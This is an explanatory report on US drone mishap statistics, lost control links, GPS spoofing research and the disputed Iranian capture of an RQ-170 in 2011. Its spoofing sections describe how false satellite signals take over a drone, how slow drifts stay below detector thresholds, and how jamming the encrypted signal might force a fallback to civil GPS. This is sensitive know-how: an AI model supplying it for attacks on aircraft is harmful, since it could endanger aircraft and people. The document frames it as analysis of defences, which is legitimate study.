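The evidence for the Predator's improvement is stronger. Destroyed aircraft always count as Class A mishaps, so the loss rate cannot exceed the Class A rate, which was 4.79 per 100,000 hours after 2009. In the five years to fiscal 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 hours. The loss rate therefore fell by about two thirds or more, and no change in accounting for damage can explain that. However, the earlier figure may include some aircraft lost to enemy fire.

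The threshold also makes accidents to cheap aircraft less likely to count. A Predator cost about $4 million, so at a threshold of $2 million an accident counted only if the damage came to at least half the aircraft's price. On a fighter worth many times as much, a modest engine fire is enough. The gap between the Predator's accident rate and that of fighters was therefore probably larger than the table suggests.

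### Which losses count

The Reaper table shows one aircraft destroyed in fiscal 2009, but at least two Reapers came down in the last three months of that year, which ended on 30 September. One crashed in July. The other was the runaway that an F-15E and the Reaper's own crew brought down on 13 September.

Most likely, the table includes the July crash and leaves out the shootdown, like the crash records that The Nation examined. Adding the shootdown would raise the year's Class A rate to 19.7 and double the number of aircraft destroyed. However, the list of losses in Afghanistan and Iraq already included one Reaper by 30 June 2009. It gives no date for that loss, which may have happened in an earlier year. If it happened in the same year as the other two, the table is missing two aircraft.

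The Air Force's statistics on serious drone accidents seem to leave out the best-known case of lost control in its drone fleet.

Losses to enemy action are the larger gap in the mishap figures. Task & Purpose's *The Iran war took a toll on the Air Force's Reaper fleet* counted at least 35 Reapers lost by April 2026. Houthi forces in Yemen shot down seven in the spring of 2025, at least 16 were lost over Iran, and 12 crashed in accidents that the Air Force had investigated since 2021. The Air Force Safety Center's *Aviation Class A Mishap Summary* (2026) lists only five aircraft of all types destroyed in fiscal 2025, so it must have left out at least two of the Reapers the Houthis shot down, and probably all seven.

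The same summary, dated 21 May, lists 14 aircraft destroyed so far in fiscal 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Aviation Mishap Task Force to Examine ‘Concerning’ Rise in Incidents* reported 11 Class A mishaps and attributed the destroyed aircraft to the war in Iran. Any accident that destroys an aircraft is a Class A mishap, so 11 mishaps could account for all 14 aircraft only if some destroyed more than one. More probably, the count of destroyed aircraft now includes some combat losses. It cannot include all of them, because 16 Reapers were lost over Iran, in addition to crewed aircraft. The 2026 count may therefore not be comparable with the five aircraft of 2025.

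### The two figures for 2023

Air Force Times (2024) reported an uncrewed mishap rate of 2.91 for fiscal 2023, using figures the Safety Center released in April 2024. The Safety Center's later chart appears to show 3.40, though both rates could have been correct when published.

A rate of 2.91 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours fits seven mishaps in about 240,000 hours, and a rate of 3.40 fits eight in about 235,000. The increase therefore probably reflects one more accident and a cut of about 2 per cent in the recorded hours. Air Force Times had warned that the figures could change as investigations progressed. An accident can move up to Class A when the repair bill exceeds the first estimate, which may also be why the Reaper's count for fiscal 2017 rose from four mishaps to six.

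*A $13 Million Military Drone Was Lost in the Mediterranean Sea* (2025) gives a third number, nine, which covers all uncrewed Class A mishaps. The Safety Center records flight and ground accidents separately and includes only those in flight in the rate, so the nine could be eight in flight and one on the ground.

The revisions are small, but they nearly always matter most for the latest year. A new annual rate for drones is based on fewer than ten accidents, so each accident added late changes the rate by a tenth or more.

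Secondary accounts can also be wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2025 that the Reaper had averaged 7.2 Class A mishaps a year from fiscal 2015 to 2021, but the yearly entries in the Safety Center's table average about 5.4. The magazine did not explain its calculation and may have included a less serious class of accident.

### The newest figures

The Safety Center last updated its public Reaper table for fiscal 2021. Public figures since then combine all Air Force drones, most of which are Reapers. The combined count of Class A mishaps, including those on the ground, was three in 2018, six in each of the next three years, four in 2022, nine in 2023 and seven in 2024. Three more had occurred by 5 August 2025.

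The same source gives 87 such mishaps over a decade, of which 44 occurred from 2018 onwards, leaving 43 for the earlier years. If the decade began in fiscal 2015, when the Air Force had 16, the average for 2015 to 2017 was about 14 a year. The count then fell to three in 2018, partly because the Air Force retired the Predator, the type with the worst record, that year.

There has been little sign of further progress since then. The rate for all drones was 3.40 in fiscal 2023, higher than the Reaper's 2.05 in fiscal 2017. The difference could be chance, because a fleet with an underlying rate of 2.05 would average about 4.8 mishaps in 235,000 hours and would have eight or more in about one year out of nine.

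The Air Force had 30 Class A mishaps involving crewed and uncrewed aircraft in fiscal 2020 and 21 in fiscal 2021, according to Air Force Times (2022), which put the crewed mishap rate for fiscal 2021 at 0.94. Fiscal 2024 was the Air Force's worst year in a decade by mishap rate, and fiscal 2025 had its fewest Class A mishaps in a decade.

Air & Space Forces Magazine described the mishap rate, based on 11 mishaps by late May 2026, as the lowest this decade, but that may be premature. The Safety Center's chart gives a rate of 1.16 per 100,000 flight hours for the 14 aircraft destroyed so far, which implies about 1.21 million hours. The rate of 0.42 for the five aircraft destroyed in all of fiscal 2025 implies 1.19 million. A war could have led the Air Force to fly a full year's hours in under eight months, but it seems likelier that the chart divides a part-year count by a full year's hours.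 If the Air Force flew at the 2025 pace, the true rate of destruction was about 1.8. If the Class A rate uses the same hours, it is too low by the same proportion.

The Reaper fleet is shrinking. The Air Force ended production in 2020 and had about 230 Reapers in September 2024. Roughly 40 had crashed or been shot down by August 2026 since hostilities with Iran increased in 2025, according to an Aviation Safety Network count cited by Task & Purpose (2026). In September 2026 Congress was considering legislation to stop the Air Force from retiring more of them (Stassis, 2026, *Heavy losses of MQ-9 Reaper to factor in future plans to divest*). Enemy fire now destroys more Reapers than accidents do, so the accident rate covers a minority of the losses.

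### The Washington Post's count

The Safety Center's tables cover only one service. The best-known count of American military drone crashes across all the services remains a database that the Washington Post published in June 2014. It lists 418 major crashes from 2001 to 2013, of which 194 were Class A. The Post's reporters built it from accident reports and other records obtained under freedom-of-information law.

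Links to the aircraft were disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the 194 worst crashes, or at least 49. The finding covers only the worst crashes, probably because the military withheld details of the less costly ones.

The database is also limited to accidents that the services recorded and agreed to release. It leaves out minor accidents involving large drones, and military records would not include aircraft flown by the CIA. It ends in 2013, before the Air Force retired the Predator, so its figure of one quarter applies to the drones used in the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, many of which no longer fly, and not to the present fleet.

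### Sorting accidents by cause

*A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004), written for the FAA, compared accidents among several types of US military drone. Human factors were involved in 21 to 68 per cent of accidents, depending on the type, and in most types electrical or mechanical failure was the more common cause. *Human Factors in Remotely Piloted Aircraft Operations* (Tvaryanas, Thompson and Constable, 2006) examined 221 mishaps over ten years across the US services and found human causes in more than half. Both studies predate most of these fleets' flight hours.

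The two results are compatible because they depend on how the researchers count causes. The Reaper lost in September 2023 had a generator failure, then a series of crew errors, then a dead satellite link. A study that assigns one cause to each accident must choose among these, while one that records every contributing factor would put the accident in all three groups, and its percentages would add up to more than 100.

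Lost links disappear particularly easily in this kind of sorting. The Air Force's 2003 analysis used three groups. The first was operations. The second, logistics and maintenance, included faults in design and manufacture. The third, miscellaneous, took in weather, wildlife and accidents with too little information to classify. There was no group for lost links. Sorted this way, five accidents in which the link failed would end up as follows:

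- The Predator of April 2009, with its short circuit, would go under logistics and maintenance.
- The Reaper of May 2015, probably struck by lightning, would be miscellaneous.
- The Predator of March 2016, with its mismatched levers, would go under operations.
- The Global Hawk of June 2017, with its false navigation data, would go under logistics and maintenance.
- The Predator of September 2017, which vanished, would be miscellaneous for lack of evidence.

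This is defensible, since a link usually fails because something else failed first. But such a table therefore does not show how many links were lost.

### From crashes to lost control

Crash rates do not measure how often crews lose control of their aircraft. They include accidents in which the crew kept control until the end, such as that of the Reaper that lost its propeller over the Mediterranean. They exclude drones that stop responding to commands but land safely, and apparently some that their owners shoot down.

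The sources allow only a rough estimate of how often crashes involved a failed link. Applying the Post's figure of a quarter of crashes to the Predator's rate of 4.79 per 100,000 hours gives about 1.2, or one crash in roughly 80,000 hours. The Reaper's rate of 3.17 gives about 0.8, or one in 125,000 hours. These estimates cover roughly the five years before 2014 and rest on the assumption that failed links were involved in the same share of crashes for these two Air Force types as for all the services' drones.

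The figure overstates how often a broken link led to lost control, because in some of these crashes the link failed only after the aircraft was already falling, but it also leaves out every aircraft that survived. Nobody can say which error is larger without knowing how often links fail and how often the lost-link profile then fails too. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet loses its link once in 1,000 hours and the profile goes wrong in one of every 200 cases, giving one runaway in 200,000 hours. If the profile went wrong in one of every 20 cases, the fleet would have ten times as many runaways, but the crash rate would barely change if most of those aircraft came down safely or their crews recovered them.

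The Air Force probably has much of this information, since its ground control stations record the state of the link, but it does not publish the number of lost links. Accident rates show that American drones became much safer to fly between 2005 and 2017, but without those counts they are a poor guide to how reliably an aircraft behaves when its crew loses contact with it.

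## Experiments on misleading a drone with false navigation signals

Accident records seldom identify a false position as the cause, because the instruments show nothing wrong and the wreck looks like any other. Researchers can study the problem by sending false satellite signals to their own drone and watching where it goes. In the best-known tests, in June 2012, engineer Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin made a small helicopter drone dive towards the desert floor in New Mexico.

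### The White Sands test

Iran's claim to have captured an American drone with false navigation signals in 2011 was one reason for the test. The Department of Homeland Security let Humphreys's group run it at White Sands Missile Range, provided that the university supplied the staff, the equipment and the target. According to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Using Unmanned Aerial Systems Within the Homeland* (2013), which prints Humphreys's testimony, the target was a Hornet Mini, an $80,000 helicopter of a type that police forces used. Its flight computer combined readings from an altimeter, an electronic compass, motion sensors and an ordinary civil GPS receiver.

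The transmitter was on a hilltop 620 metres away. The helicopter hovered on autopilot at 50 feet (15 metres) according to the testimony, or about 60 feet according to *Drone Hack* (Shepard, Bhatti and Humphreys, 2012). The false signals at first matched the real ones, so the receiver switched to them without interruption. They then indicated that the helicopter was rising, and the autopilot compensated by descending until a safety pilot took manual control about 10 feet (3 metres) above the ground.

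The operator's link to the helicopter worked throughout, and Humphreys testified that nothing looked wrong to the operator. A ground control station usually displays the position the aircraft has computed, so a false position looks normal on the screen. The safety pilot could see the helicopter falling, but a crew flying by satellite link from another continent could notice the problem only from the video.

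Two onboard safeguards did not protect the helicopter. The GPS receiver compared the satellite signals and discarded any that disagreed, but the false signals all agreed. For its height, the helicopter relied on an altimeter, which was not under attack, rather than on GPS. However, Shepard and his co-authors found that the software also used the vertical speed from GPS to predict the next height, and this was enough to bring the aircraft down.

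The team said the Hornet Mini was in its "stock" configuration. According to the manufacturer's account in *Adaptive Flight And University Of Texas Carry Out GPS Spoofing Tests* (Rees, 2012), the aircraft had a mode for flying without GPS, but it was turned off because the purpose was to test a drone that relied on GPS. The experiment therefore shows what can happen to such a drone, but not whether the manufacturer's fallback would have protected it. The fallback would also have needed a trigger, which jamming obviously provides but well-made false signals may not.

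The team claimed only short-term control. Once the false signals have taken over, the autopilot no longer corrects the aircraft's true position. The attacker has to do this instead, and must constantly know that position to within a few metres. Shepard and colleagues concluded that crashing a drone was not difficult but steering it precisely was.

Kerns, Shepard and colleagues (2014), in *Unmanned Aircraft Capture and Control Via GPS Spoofing*, analysed both open attacks and ones designed to escape detection, and concluded that a captured drone could fly far from its planned route without raising an alarm. Bhatti and Humphreys (2017), in *Hostile Control of Ships via False GPS Signals*, extended the work to ships. *An Experimental Study of GPS Spoofing and Takeover Attacks on UAVs* describes tests on popular DJI and Autel drones in a closed chamber, where the researchers tried to control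 every movement with false GPS signals alone. Some of their strategies were designed for particular models, which suggests that a method that works on one drone may fail on another.

### Civil and military receivers

GPS satellites broadcast separate civil and military signals. The civil signal follows a published format, so anyone with suitable equipment can imitate it. The military signal is encrypted, and a forger cannot produce a convincing copy without the secret keys. Humphreys compared the civil signal to Monopoly money, which has a detailed design but no protection against counterfeiting.

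He agreed at the hearing that his results did not extend to encrypted receivers. The subcommittee's chairman, Michael McCaul, went further and said that such an attack "could not be done" to a military drone. The Texas team had attacked a civil drone and a civil timing receiver, so this conclusion is based on how encryption works rather than on a test.

Encryption prevents forgery but not jamming. Shepard and his co-authors reported that some experts conjecture that an enemy could jam the military signal and imitate the civil one, if the drone's software falls back on civil GPS when it loses the military signal. Whether a particular drone does so is rarely public.

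An enemy could also receive genuine signals and rebroadcast them after a short delay, a technique that *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection with Variable Antenna Orientations* (2025) lists among the common forms of spoofing. In principle this works on encrypted signals too, since the enemy does not need to decrypt them. But the drone would compute the position of the enemy's receiving antenna as its own, with its clock slightly late. The enemy would therefore have much less control over the false position than with forged signals, and a receiver with an accurate clock might detect the delay.

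Many military drones have no encrypted receiver. Humphreys testified that such receivers were bulkier and more expensive than civil ones, and that the US restricted who could use them. In this respect, a cheap attack drone built from commercial parts is more like the Hornet Mini than a Reaper. Its designers can add receivers for other countries' satellite systems, so that an attacker must imitate several sets of signals at once. Humphreys thought this was a worthwhile improvement, but noted that the attacker's work grows only in proportion to the number of systems.

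### Why a slow drift is harder to catch than a jump

A drone that combines satellite and inertial data continually predicts its position from its motion sensors and compares the prediction with the satellite reading. If the drone is flying at 40 metres per second and the satellite position jumps 500 metres in one second, the software can reject the reading because the motion sensors measured no such acceleration.

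If the satellite position instead drifts sideways by an extra half metre each second, its difference from the inertial system's position looks like ordinary sensor error, which the software uses satellite readings to correct. The software may then adjust the motion sensor readings to match the false signal, so that the two positions no longer disagree.

Better motion sensors limit how quickly an attacker can shift a drone's computed position without being detected. In his testimony to the House Committee on Homeland Security, Humphreys estimated that a false acceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared might go undetected on a small drone, but only 0.1 on a larger aircraft with better sensors, provided that its software looks for suspicious accelerations. After one minute, these rates put the computed position 900 metres and 180 metres from the true one. The lower limit slows only the start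 of an attack, because the false speed has by then reached 6 metres per second, and holding it there adds almost 22 km of error every hour without further acceleration.

Khazraei, Meng and Pajic (2024) showed mathematically in *Black-box Stealthy GPS Attacks on Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* that false GPS data alone can push a drone any distance off course without triggering any detector, if the drone's control system is stable in a particular sense. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) also describes slow attacks as hard to detect, because they resemble natural GPS drift and stay below monitors' alarm thresholds.

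### How far a drone strays on inertial navigation alone

A drone that detects false signals can ignore the satellites and continue on inertial navigation. US airline rules give a useful drift rate. Appendix G to Part 121 of the federal aviation regulations allows an inertial system an error of no more than 2 nautical miles (3.7 km) per hour on 95 per cent of flights lasting up to ten hours. An aircraft that drifts at exactly this rate and cruises at 300 km/h would have these errors:

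| Time without satellites | Distance flown | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 300 km | 3.7 km |
| 3 hours | 900 km | 11 km |
| 5 hours | 1,500 km | 18.5 km |

After three hours the error is only about 1.2 per cent of the distance flown. A Reaper with an 11 km error could still get within radio range of a crew at its base, but an attack drone would miss its target, and either could cross a border its route was meant to avoid.

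Over hours, the position error of a good inertial navigation system grows roughly in proportion to time. A constant sensor error alone would make it grow with the square of time, but gravity limits the growth. As the computed position moves away from the true one, the system's estimate of which way is down tilts slightly, and the resulting false reading pulls the computed position back. Small drones carry much cheaper sensors than airliners do, and their errors can grow too quickly for this effect to help.

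The figures in the table hold only if the drone started from a correct position. If it detects a slow attack late, its starting position already includes the error the attacker introduced, and its motion sensors may have adjusted to the false signal. A computer that also keeps a separate inertial solution, uncorrected by satellites, would avoid the sensor problem.

In *A Safety Constrained Control Framework for UAVs in GPS Denied Environment*, Wan, Kim and colleagues (2019) use drift to calculate an "escape time", after which the position error becomes intolerable. Their controller tries to fly the drone out of the false transmitter's range before then. At the airline drift rate, an aircraft that can tolerate 500 metres of error has about eight minutes, in which it covers 40 km at 300 km/h. That might be enough to escape one transmitter, but it would not be enough where interference covers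 a whole region, as around the Baltic in 2026.

### Ways to detect false signals

The simplest defence is to measure the strength of the incoming radio signals. At White Sands the false signals were at least ten times as strong as the genuine ones, and Humphreys testified that a simple power sensor would have detected them. A careful attacker can make the false signals only slightly stronger than the genuine ones, and such a sensor will usually fail to detect them.

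The direction of the signals is harder to fake, because genuine signals come from satellites spread across the sky, while false ones usually come from a single transmitter. A Cornell University team tested a receiver based on this principle against the Texas transmitter at White Sands. The receiver detected every attack on which the team used it, in less than a second and without a false alarm, but it was still under development, and Humphreys expected it to cost several times as much as an ordinary receiver. *C/N0 Analysis-Based GPS Spoofing Detection*, which is aimed at light aircraft, proposes a cheaper version that needs only measurements standard receivers already produce. It compares how the strength of each satellite's signal changes when the antenna tilts. Genuine signals change by different amounts because the satellites lie in different directions, and false ones do not follow that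 pattern.

Drones flying in formation can compare their readings, but a transmitter that shifts all their computed positions by the same amount leaves the apparent distances between them unchanged. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) calls this a "structural blind spot" (GNSS is the general term for satellite navigation) and proposes checking the formation against a fixed outside reference. *Detecting Formation-Preserving GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms through Transmitter Parallax* (2026) proposes a test based on direction. A nearby transmitter lies in a slightly different direction from each drone, while a satellite 20,000 km away lies in almost the same direction from all of them. In the paper's simulations, the attack stood out about 123 times more strongly when the formation was 300 metres across than when it was 90. With fairly noisy receivers, three versions of an earlier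 method failed to detect an attack in 1.4 to 5.5 square kilometres of the simulated map, while the new test failed in a single cell. The test's range is limited because the difference in direction shrinks as the transmitter moves away.

Panda and Guo (2025), in *Real-Time Bayesian Detection of Drift-Evasive GNSS Spoofing*, monitor the software that steers the drone instead of the radio signal. The software, trained by trial and error, continually estimates how well the flight is going, and a lasting change in that estimate may mean that the position is false. They report that their method detects slow-drift attacks more accurately than conventional detectors, with fewer false alarms and fewer missed attacks. The 2026 survey is more cautious about learned detectors in general, citing a shortage of realistic training data, the limited computing power on small drones and the difficulty of checking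 the detectors in real flight.

Matching camera images to stored satellite maps would also detect a slow drift, because each match gives a new position that does not depend on radio signals or earlier estimates. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* cites DeepSIM, a method that detects spoofing this way. Cloud, darkness and open water limit this approach, as do changes to the landscape since the map was made. Cameras can also replace satellite navigation altogether.

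A drone that detects an attack also needs a safe way to respond. Humphreys recommended requiring civil drones above 18 pounds (8 kg) to withstand four standard attacks in a laboratory, but he would have passed a drone that either remained unaffected or only detected the attack. A drone with no other way to navigate would therefore pass if it detected the attack, but it would still be lost.

### How the tests differ from combat

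The White Sands test was in several ways easier for the attacker than a battlefield would be. The target hovered at a known place less than a kilometre away, and the team could watch it. To steer a moving drone as precisely, an enemy would have to track it by radar or laser. This counts against claims that an enemy quietly flew a drone to a chosen runway.

An attacker who only wants to confuse the drone, and does not mind being noticed, can use a cruder attack that needs neither close alignment with the real signals nor the target's position. Humphreys estimated that his own transmitter could have a range of several tens of kilometres and thought a major state would be well able to build a similar device. In a war, attackers may also use several transmitters at once while jamming the satellite signals and the command link, which could defeat detectors designed to find a single source.

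Defences have also been tested in easier conditions than those outdoors. *SemperFi* (2021), a drone receiver built to remove false signals, was tested against spoofing and jamming in an anechoic chamber, a room whose lining absorbs radio reflections. Outdoors, signals bounce off buildings and the ground, and Humphreys warned that these reflections can confuse some detectors when the receiver is moving.

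False alarms matter more in service than in a short trial. A detector that checked once a second and was wrong once in 100,000 checks would raise a false alarm about every 28 hours of flight, or about 10,500 times in the 292,000 hours that the Reaper fleet flew in fiscal 2017. If each alarm made the aircraft abandon satellite navigation, the detector could cause more trouble than it prevented. Cornell's trials without a false alarm were encouraging, but they were too few to show that the rate is low enough.

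## The dispute over Iran's capture of the RQ-170 in 2011

In 2011 Iran obtained an RQ-170 Sentinel, an unarmed American flying wing that Lockheed Martin shaped to evade radar. The US Air Force did not admit that the aircraft existed until December 2009. Iran claims to have captured the drone with false navigation signals, and this claim helped to prompt the White Sands test. The two governments still disagree about how Iran got the drone. Both probably hold unpublished evidence, and each has a reason to prefer its own version.

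### What both governments accept

On 4 December 2011 Iranian media reported that the armed forces had downed an American drone near the eastern border, and a military official said it was an RQ-170 with minor damage. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan replied that operators had "lost control" of an uncrewed aircraft, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. drone ‘downed’ by Iran may have been lost over Afghanistan* (2011). Four days later Iranian television showed a pale flying wing. American officials said privately that it resembled an RQ-170, the Los Angeles Times' *Iranian TV shows images of ‘downed’ U.S. drone* (2011) reported. Captain John Kirby, a Pentagon spokesman, said only that the US had not recovered its missing drone.

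Raddatz and Martinez (2011), in *Is U.S. Drone Shown on Iran TV Real?*, reported that some officials at first suspected the aircraft Iran showed was a model, because it looked pristine and US imagery indicated that the Sentinel had not landed intact. Later the same day, officials allowed that Iran might have rebuilt the wreck to show on television. By 9 December, an Associated Press source accepted that the video showed the lost drone, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *AP source* (2011).

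On 12 December President Obama said of the drone, "We have asked for it back" (ABC News, *Obama*, 2011), but Iran kept it. His statement was his administration's first open confirmation that Iran had the aircraft, according to Naharnet's *Obama Demands Iran Return Downed U.S. Drone*. He did not explain why it had failed to return to its base in Afghanistan. On 14 December Defense Secretary Leon Panetta also declined to discuss the operation (Miles, *Panetta defends intelligence operations*, 2011).

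### Iran's account

Iran's first reports suggested that its forces had shot the drone down. Iran's ambassador to the United Nations, Mohammad Khazaee, gave the official version in a letter of protest, published in the United Nations' *Identical letters dated 8 December 2011 from the Permanent Representative* (2011). He wrote that the RQ-170 had flown 250 km into Iran, to the area north of Tabas, where it met "prompt and forceful action" by the armed forces. He did not mention false signals in describing the capture.

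The detailed story comes from one unnamed engineer, whom Scott Peterson and an Iranian colleague interviewed for The Christian Science Monitor's *Iran hijacked US drone, says Iranian engineer*. He described three steps:

1. Iranian specialists jammed the communications link, which forced the drone onto its autopilot.
2. They fed it false GPS data, including altitude, so that it took a place in Iran for its home base in Afghanistan.
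3. The drone landed itself near Kashmar, about 225 km inside Iran. The altitude was wrong by a few metres, which damaged the underside, so Iran covered it for the television pictures.

The engineer said that nobody had needed to break into the encrypted command link. He added that Iran had been watching American drones since 2007 and had learned from several it had captured or shot down.

The best support for his story is that an Iranian officer had described the method beforehand. In September 2011 General Moharam Gholizadeh, a deputy commander for electronic warfare, told the Iranian news agency Fars that his forces were working on something "one step ahead of jamming". He claimed they could change the path of a GPS-guided missile by giving it information of their choosing. Fars later removed the interview from its Persian site. Robert Densmore, a former US Navy electronic warfare specialist,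 told the Monitor that diverting a drone this way was "certainly possible", though not easy.

The engineer may have been repeating what colleagues told him about the capture. He belonged to one of many teams that studied the aircraft afterward, and the Monitor did not describe him as one of the specialists who brought it down. His landing place, Kashmar, is also hard to reconcile with the ambassador's letter because it is about 230 km from Tabas. The two accounts are consistent if Iranian forces first interfered with the drone north of Tabas and it then flew on to Kashmar, but neither man described this.

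### The American account

On 5 December Kirby told reporters that the operators had lost control of the aircraft and that there was no indication of "hostile activity of any kind". An unnamed senior military official also ruled out jamming and cyber attack, according to ABC News' *U.S. Continues Radio Silence on Drone Held by Iran* (2011). After the Monitor published its interview, Fox News' *Iran Hijacked Spy Drone With GPS Hack?* (2011) quoted another unnamed official calling the hijacking claim "ludicrous".

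The argument behind these denials is that the RQ-170's lost-link profile should have sent it home if it was jammed. Loren Thompson, a defence analyst and paid consultant to Lockheed, told reporters that the aircraft was programmed to fly back to its base if it lost its data link. An industry executive agreed that its failure to return pointed to a "catastrophic" technical malfunction, according to the Pakistani newspaper Dawn (2011). Thompson thought malfunctions and mistakes were more likely because the type was new and the fleet small.

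Ynetnews' *Officials* reports that a senior official who had seen the assessment of the loss told CNN that the guidance system had failed and that a satellite had soon located the wreck. A guidance failure could explain both the lost link and the failure to return. A satellite antenna on a moving aircraft has to point at the satellite, and it normally relies on the aircraft's own position and heading data. If these data were badly wrong, the crew would lose contact and the drone could not navigate home.

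Investigators were also considering pilot error together with mechanical failure, according to AFP's *Pilot error may have caused Iran drone crash*. A source familiar with the aircraft said its operators could have crashed and destroyed it while it was still high, but that its shape made a catastrophic crash impossible once it was low. If that is true, the crew could still send commands for some time after the trouble began, which does not fit an ambush that started by cutting the link.

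The American side also changed its story. Its first statement placed the drone over western Afghanistan, and officials told Raddatz and Martinez that it had glided into Iran after an innocent malfunction. Such a glide is unlikely. Industry insiders put the drone's cruising height at around 50,000 feet (15,200 metres), some 14,000 metres above the ground at Kashmar. Even if it had started gliding exactly at the border, it would have had to travel 225 km in a straight line away from its base, moving 16 metres forward for every metre it sank. Officials soon conceded anonymously that the drone had been spying over Iran for the CIA. They had a good reason to conceal the mission, but the episode shows that an early American denial in this case is weak evidence by itself.

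### Whether false signals could have done it

Within two days of the interview, David Cenciotti objected in The Aviationist, which he edits, that a GPS-only attack would mean America's most important drone had no inertial system to check its position, though even some guided bombs carry one. Engineers in the United States were firmer, saying that the RQ-170 steers mainly by inertial navigation.

The distances in the engineer's story make this objection stronger than it looks. The drone's home base was in Afghanistan, and the drone came down about 225 km inside Iran. If its navigation system placed it at that base, its computed position was wrong by at least that distance when it came down. The White Sands attack had to shift its target's computed position by only a few metres.

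Attackers could have built up a 225 km error slowly or quickly. Todd Humphreys, who led the White Sands test, estimated a limit on false acceleration for larger aircraft. At that limit, one minute of false acceleration would produce a drift of nearly 22 km/h, which would take more than ten hours to reach 225 km. Continuous acceleration would take only 35 minutes, but by then the false drift would be some 760 km/h, which the drone's airspeed and heading instruments would contradict.

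The attackers could instead try a sudden jump in the false position after jamming satellite navigation for a while. An inertial system as good as an airliner's drifts by up to 3.7 km an hour, so a well-designed computer would reject a fix 225 km away. The engineer's account therefore works only if the RQ-170 had no working inertial system or if its software always gave satellite fixes priority over it. Either is possible in a secret aircraft that may already have had a fault, but it would be an extraordinary weakness, and nobody has produced evidence of it.

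The encryption of the military GPS signal is another obstacle. Richard Langley, a GPS expert at the University of New Brunswick, described a way around it. The encrypted signal is sent on two frequencies and the civil signal on only one of them. If Iran jammed the encrypted signal on both, the receiver might switch to the civil one. Owano (2011), in *RQ-170 drone's ambush facts spilled by Iranian engineer*, reports that other specialists thought this possible but doubted that it had happened. Langley's method also requires jamming the drone's satellite navigation, while the engineer spoke only of jamming its communications.

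The attackers would also have to know where the drone was, to within a few metres if they meant to land it. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor who doubted the story, wrote in *Iran Hijacked U.S. Drone?* (2011) that he found it "intensely interesting" whether and how Iran had spotted a stealth aircraft at all. Cenciotti suggested that the drone may have flown repetitive routes near nuclear sites, as had the stealth fighter that Serbian gunners shot down over Yugoslavia in 1999. This could explain how Iran knew when to start jamming, but guiding an aircraft onto the ground takes continuous and precise tracking, which is much harder.

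Finally, the lost-link profile may not end in a landing. In *Captured U.S. stealthy drone was hijacked exploiting GPS vulnerability* (The Aviationist, 2011), Cenciotti wrote that an RQ-170 without a link circles until the connection returns or its fuel runs out. If so, making the drone mistake a site in Iran for its home base would only have changed where it circled. Even a drone that could land itself would have come down on the heading of its home runway, so Iran would have needed flat, clear ground aligned with that heading. Eastern Iran has many dry salt flats that would be suitable. The profile remains secret, and Cenciotti based his description on how other American drones behave.

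### What the aircraft and the landing place show

Television footage showed a dent in the left wing and little other damage, but banners hid the underside and landing gear. American officials told the Wall Street Journal that the drone had broken into three pieces and that Iran had put it back together "like a puzzle", according to Ynetnews' *US official*. They also said that Iran had repainted it, pointing out that Sentinels are charcoal grey and the one on display was nearly white.

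The colour slightly favours the American version, because an aircraft in three pieces would need something to hide the joins, whereas banners alone could cover damage underneath. Lighting and cameras are unlikely to explain a change from charcoal to cream. According to the Indonesian newspaper Kompas (2011), the aviation writer Bill Sweetman asked whether the damage came from the accident or from removing parts to move the aircraft. Iran would have had to carry a large flying wing by road from the desert and might well have cut or unbolted the wings to do it, so a join is weak evidence of a crash. American officials' descriptions of the wreck also varied, from three main pieces to a "pile of rubble", as one told CNN, which could not have been turned into the aircraft shown on television within a week.

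However many pieces the drone ended up in, it must have hit the ground fairly gently. If it weighed a modest 75 kg per square metre of wing area and fell flat and out of control, it would have hit at about 120 km/h vertically. If it glided with its wings level at 200 km/h, moving 15 metres forward for each metre it sank, its vertical speed at touchdown would have been only 13 km/h, although rough ground could still have torn it apart. The part of the flight computer that keeps the wings level was therefore probably working to the end. This counts against a total failure of the aircraft, but is compatible with a guidance failure, an empty fuel tank or a landing under false signals.

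The engineer's remark about altitude is the one detail that outsiders can check. Kashmar and Kandahar, the Afghan airfield where observers first saw the RQ-170, are both a little over 1,000 metres above sea level, while Tabas is at roughly 700 metres. The match supports Kashmar as the landing place. A drop of three metres would indeed wreck the undercarriage of most aircraft, which is designed for less than half the resulting impact speed.

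The engineer's explanation is also odd because the altitude of the landing place should not matter. Someone who forges satellite signals can add any height he likes. The altitude would matter if the drone took its height from air pressure, which false signals cannot change. But pressure falls by about one hectopascal for every nine metres of height, and the weather often makes it differ by several hectopascals between places hundreds of kilometres apart. Choosing a landing place at a matching altitude would then leave an error of tens of metres, so a miss of only a few metres would have been luck. The engineer may have simplified a more complicated procedure for a reporter, or he may have fitted an explanation to damage he had seen.

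### A fault or jamming alone

Iran says it interfered with the drone and landed it, and the US denies both claims. If Iranian jamming cut the drone's link and the drone then came down by itself, both accounts would be partly right. Some observers who followed the case closely leaned toward this explanation.

Cenciotti thought that jamming had most likely broken the link and that the drone had circled until it ran out of fuel and crash-landed, perhaps after false signals had drawn it the wrong way. He believed that Iran must have been involved because it knew where to find the wreck. This inference is weak because somebody may have seen the aircraft come down, and radar can detect a stealthy aircraft more easily when it is falling or turning than when it is flying its planned route. Stephen Trimble, an analyst at FlightGlobal, thought that a Russian system called Avtobaza, which Iran had reportedly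 just bought, could have attacked the link, although others describe it as equipment for use against airborne radar. Trimble also told Fox News that the drone might have run out of fuel and malfunctioned without any interference. *Did Iran Just Create a Stealth Drone from Captured American Tech?* (Majumdar, 2014) reports that an American official conceded that Tehran's account might not be entirely inaccurate, but the official did not say which part might be true.

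Defence officials told reporters that jamming was unlikely because the control link was encrypted and ran directly to a satellite. Encryption does not prevent jamming, since noise drowns out an encrypted signal as easily as any other. The satellite link does make jamming harder, because an antenna pointed up at a satellite receives little from a transmitter on the ground, so a jammer needs a lot of power. Jamming also does not explain why the drone did not fly home. If it set off for Afghanistan, the noise would have weakened with distance and the crew might have recovered the link. Jamming alone explains the loss only if the drone's lost-link profile told it to wait inside Iran, which would have been a poor choice for a secret mission.

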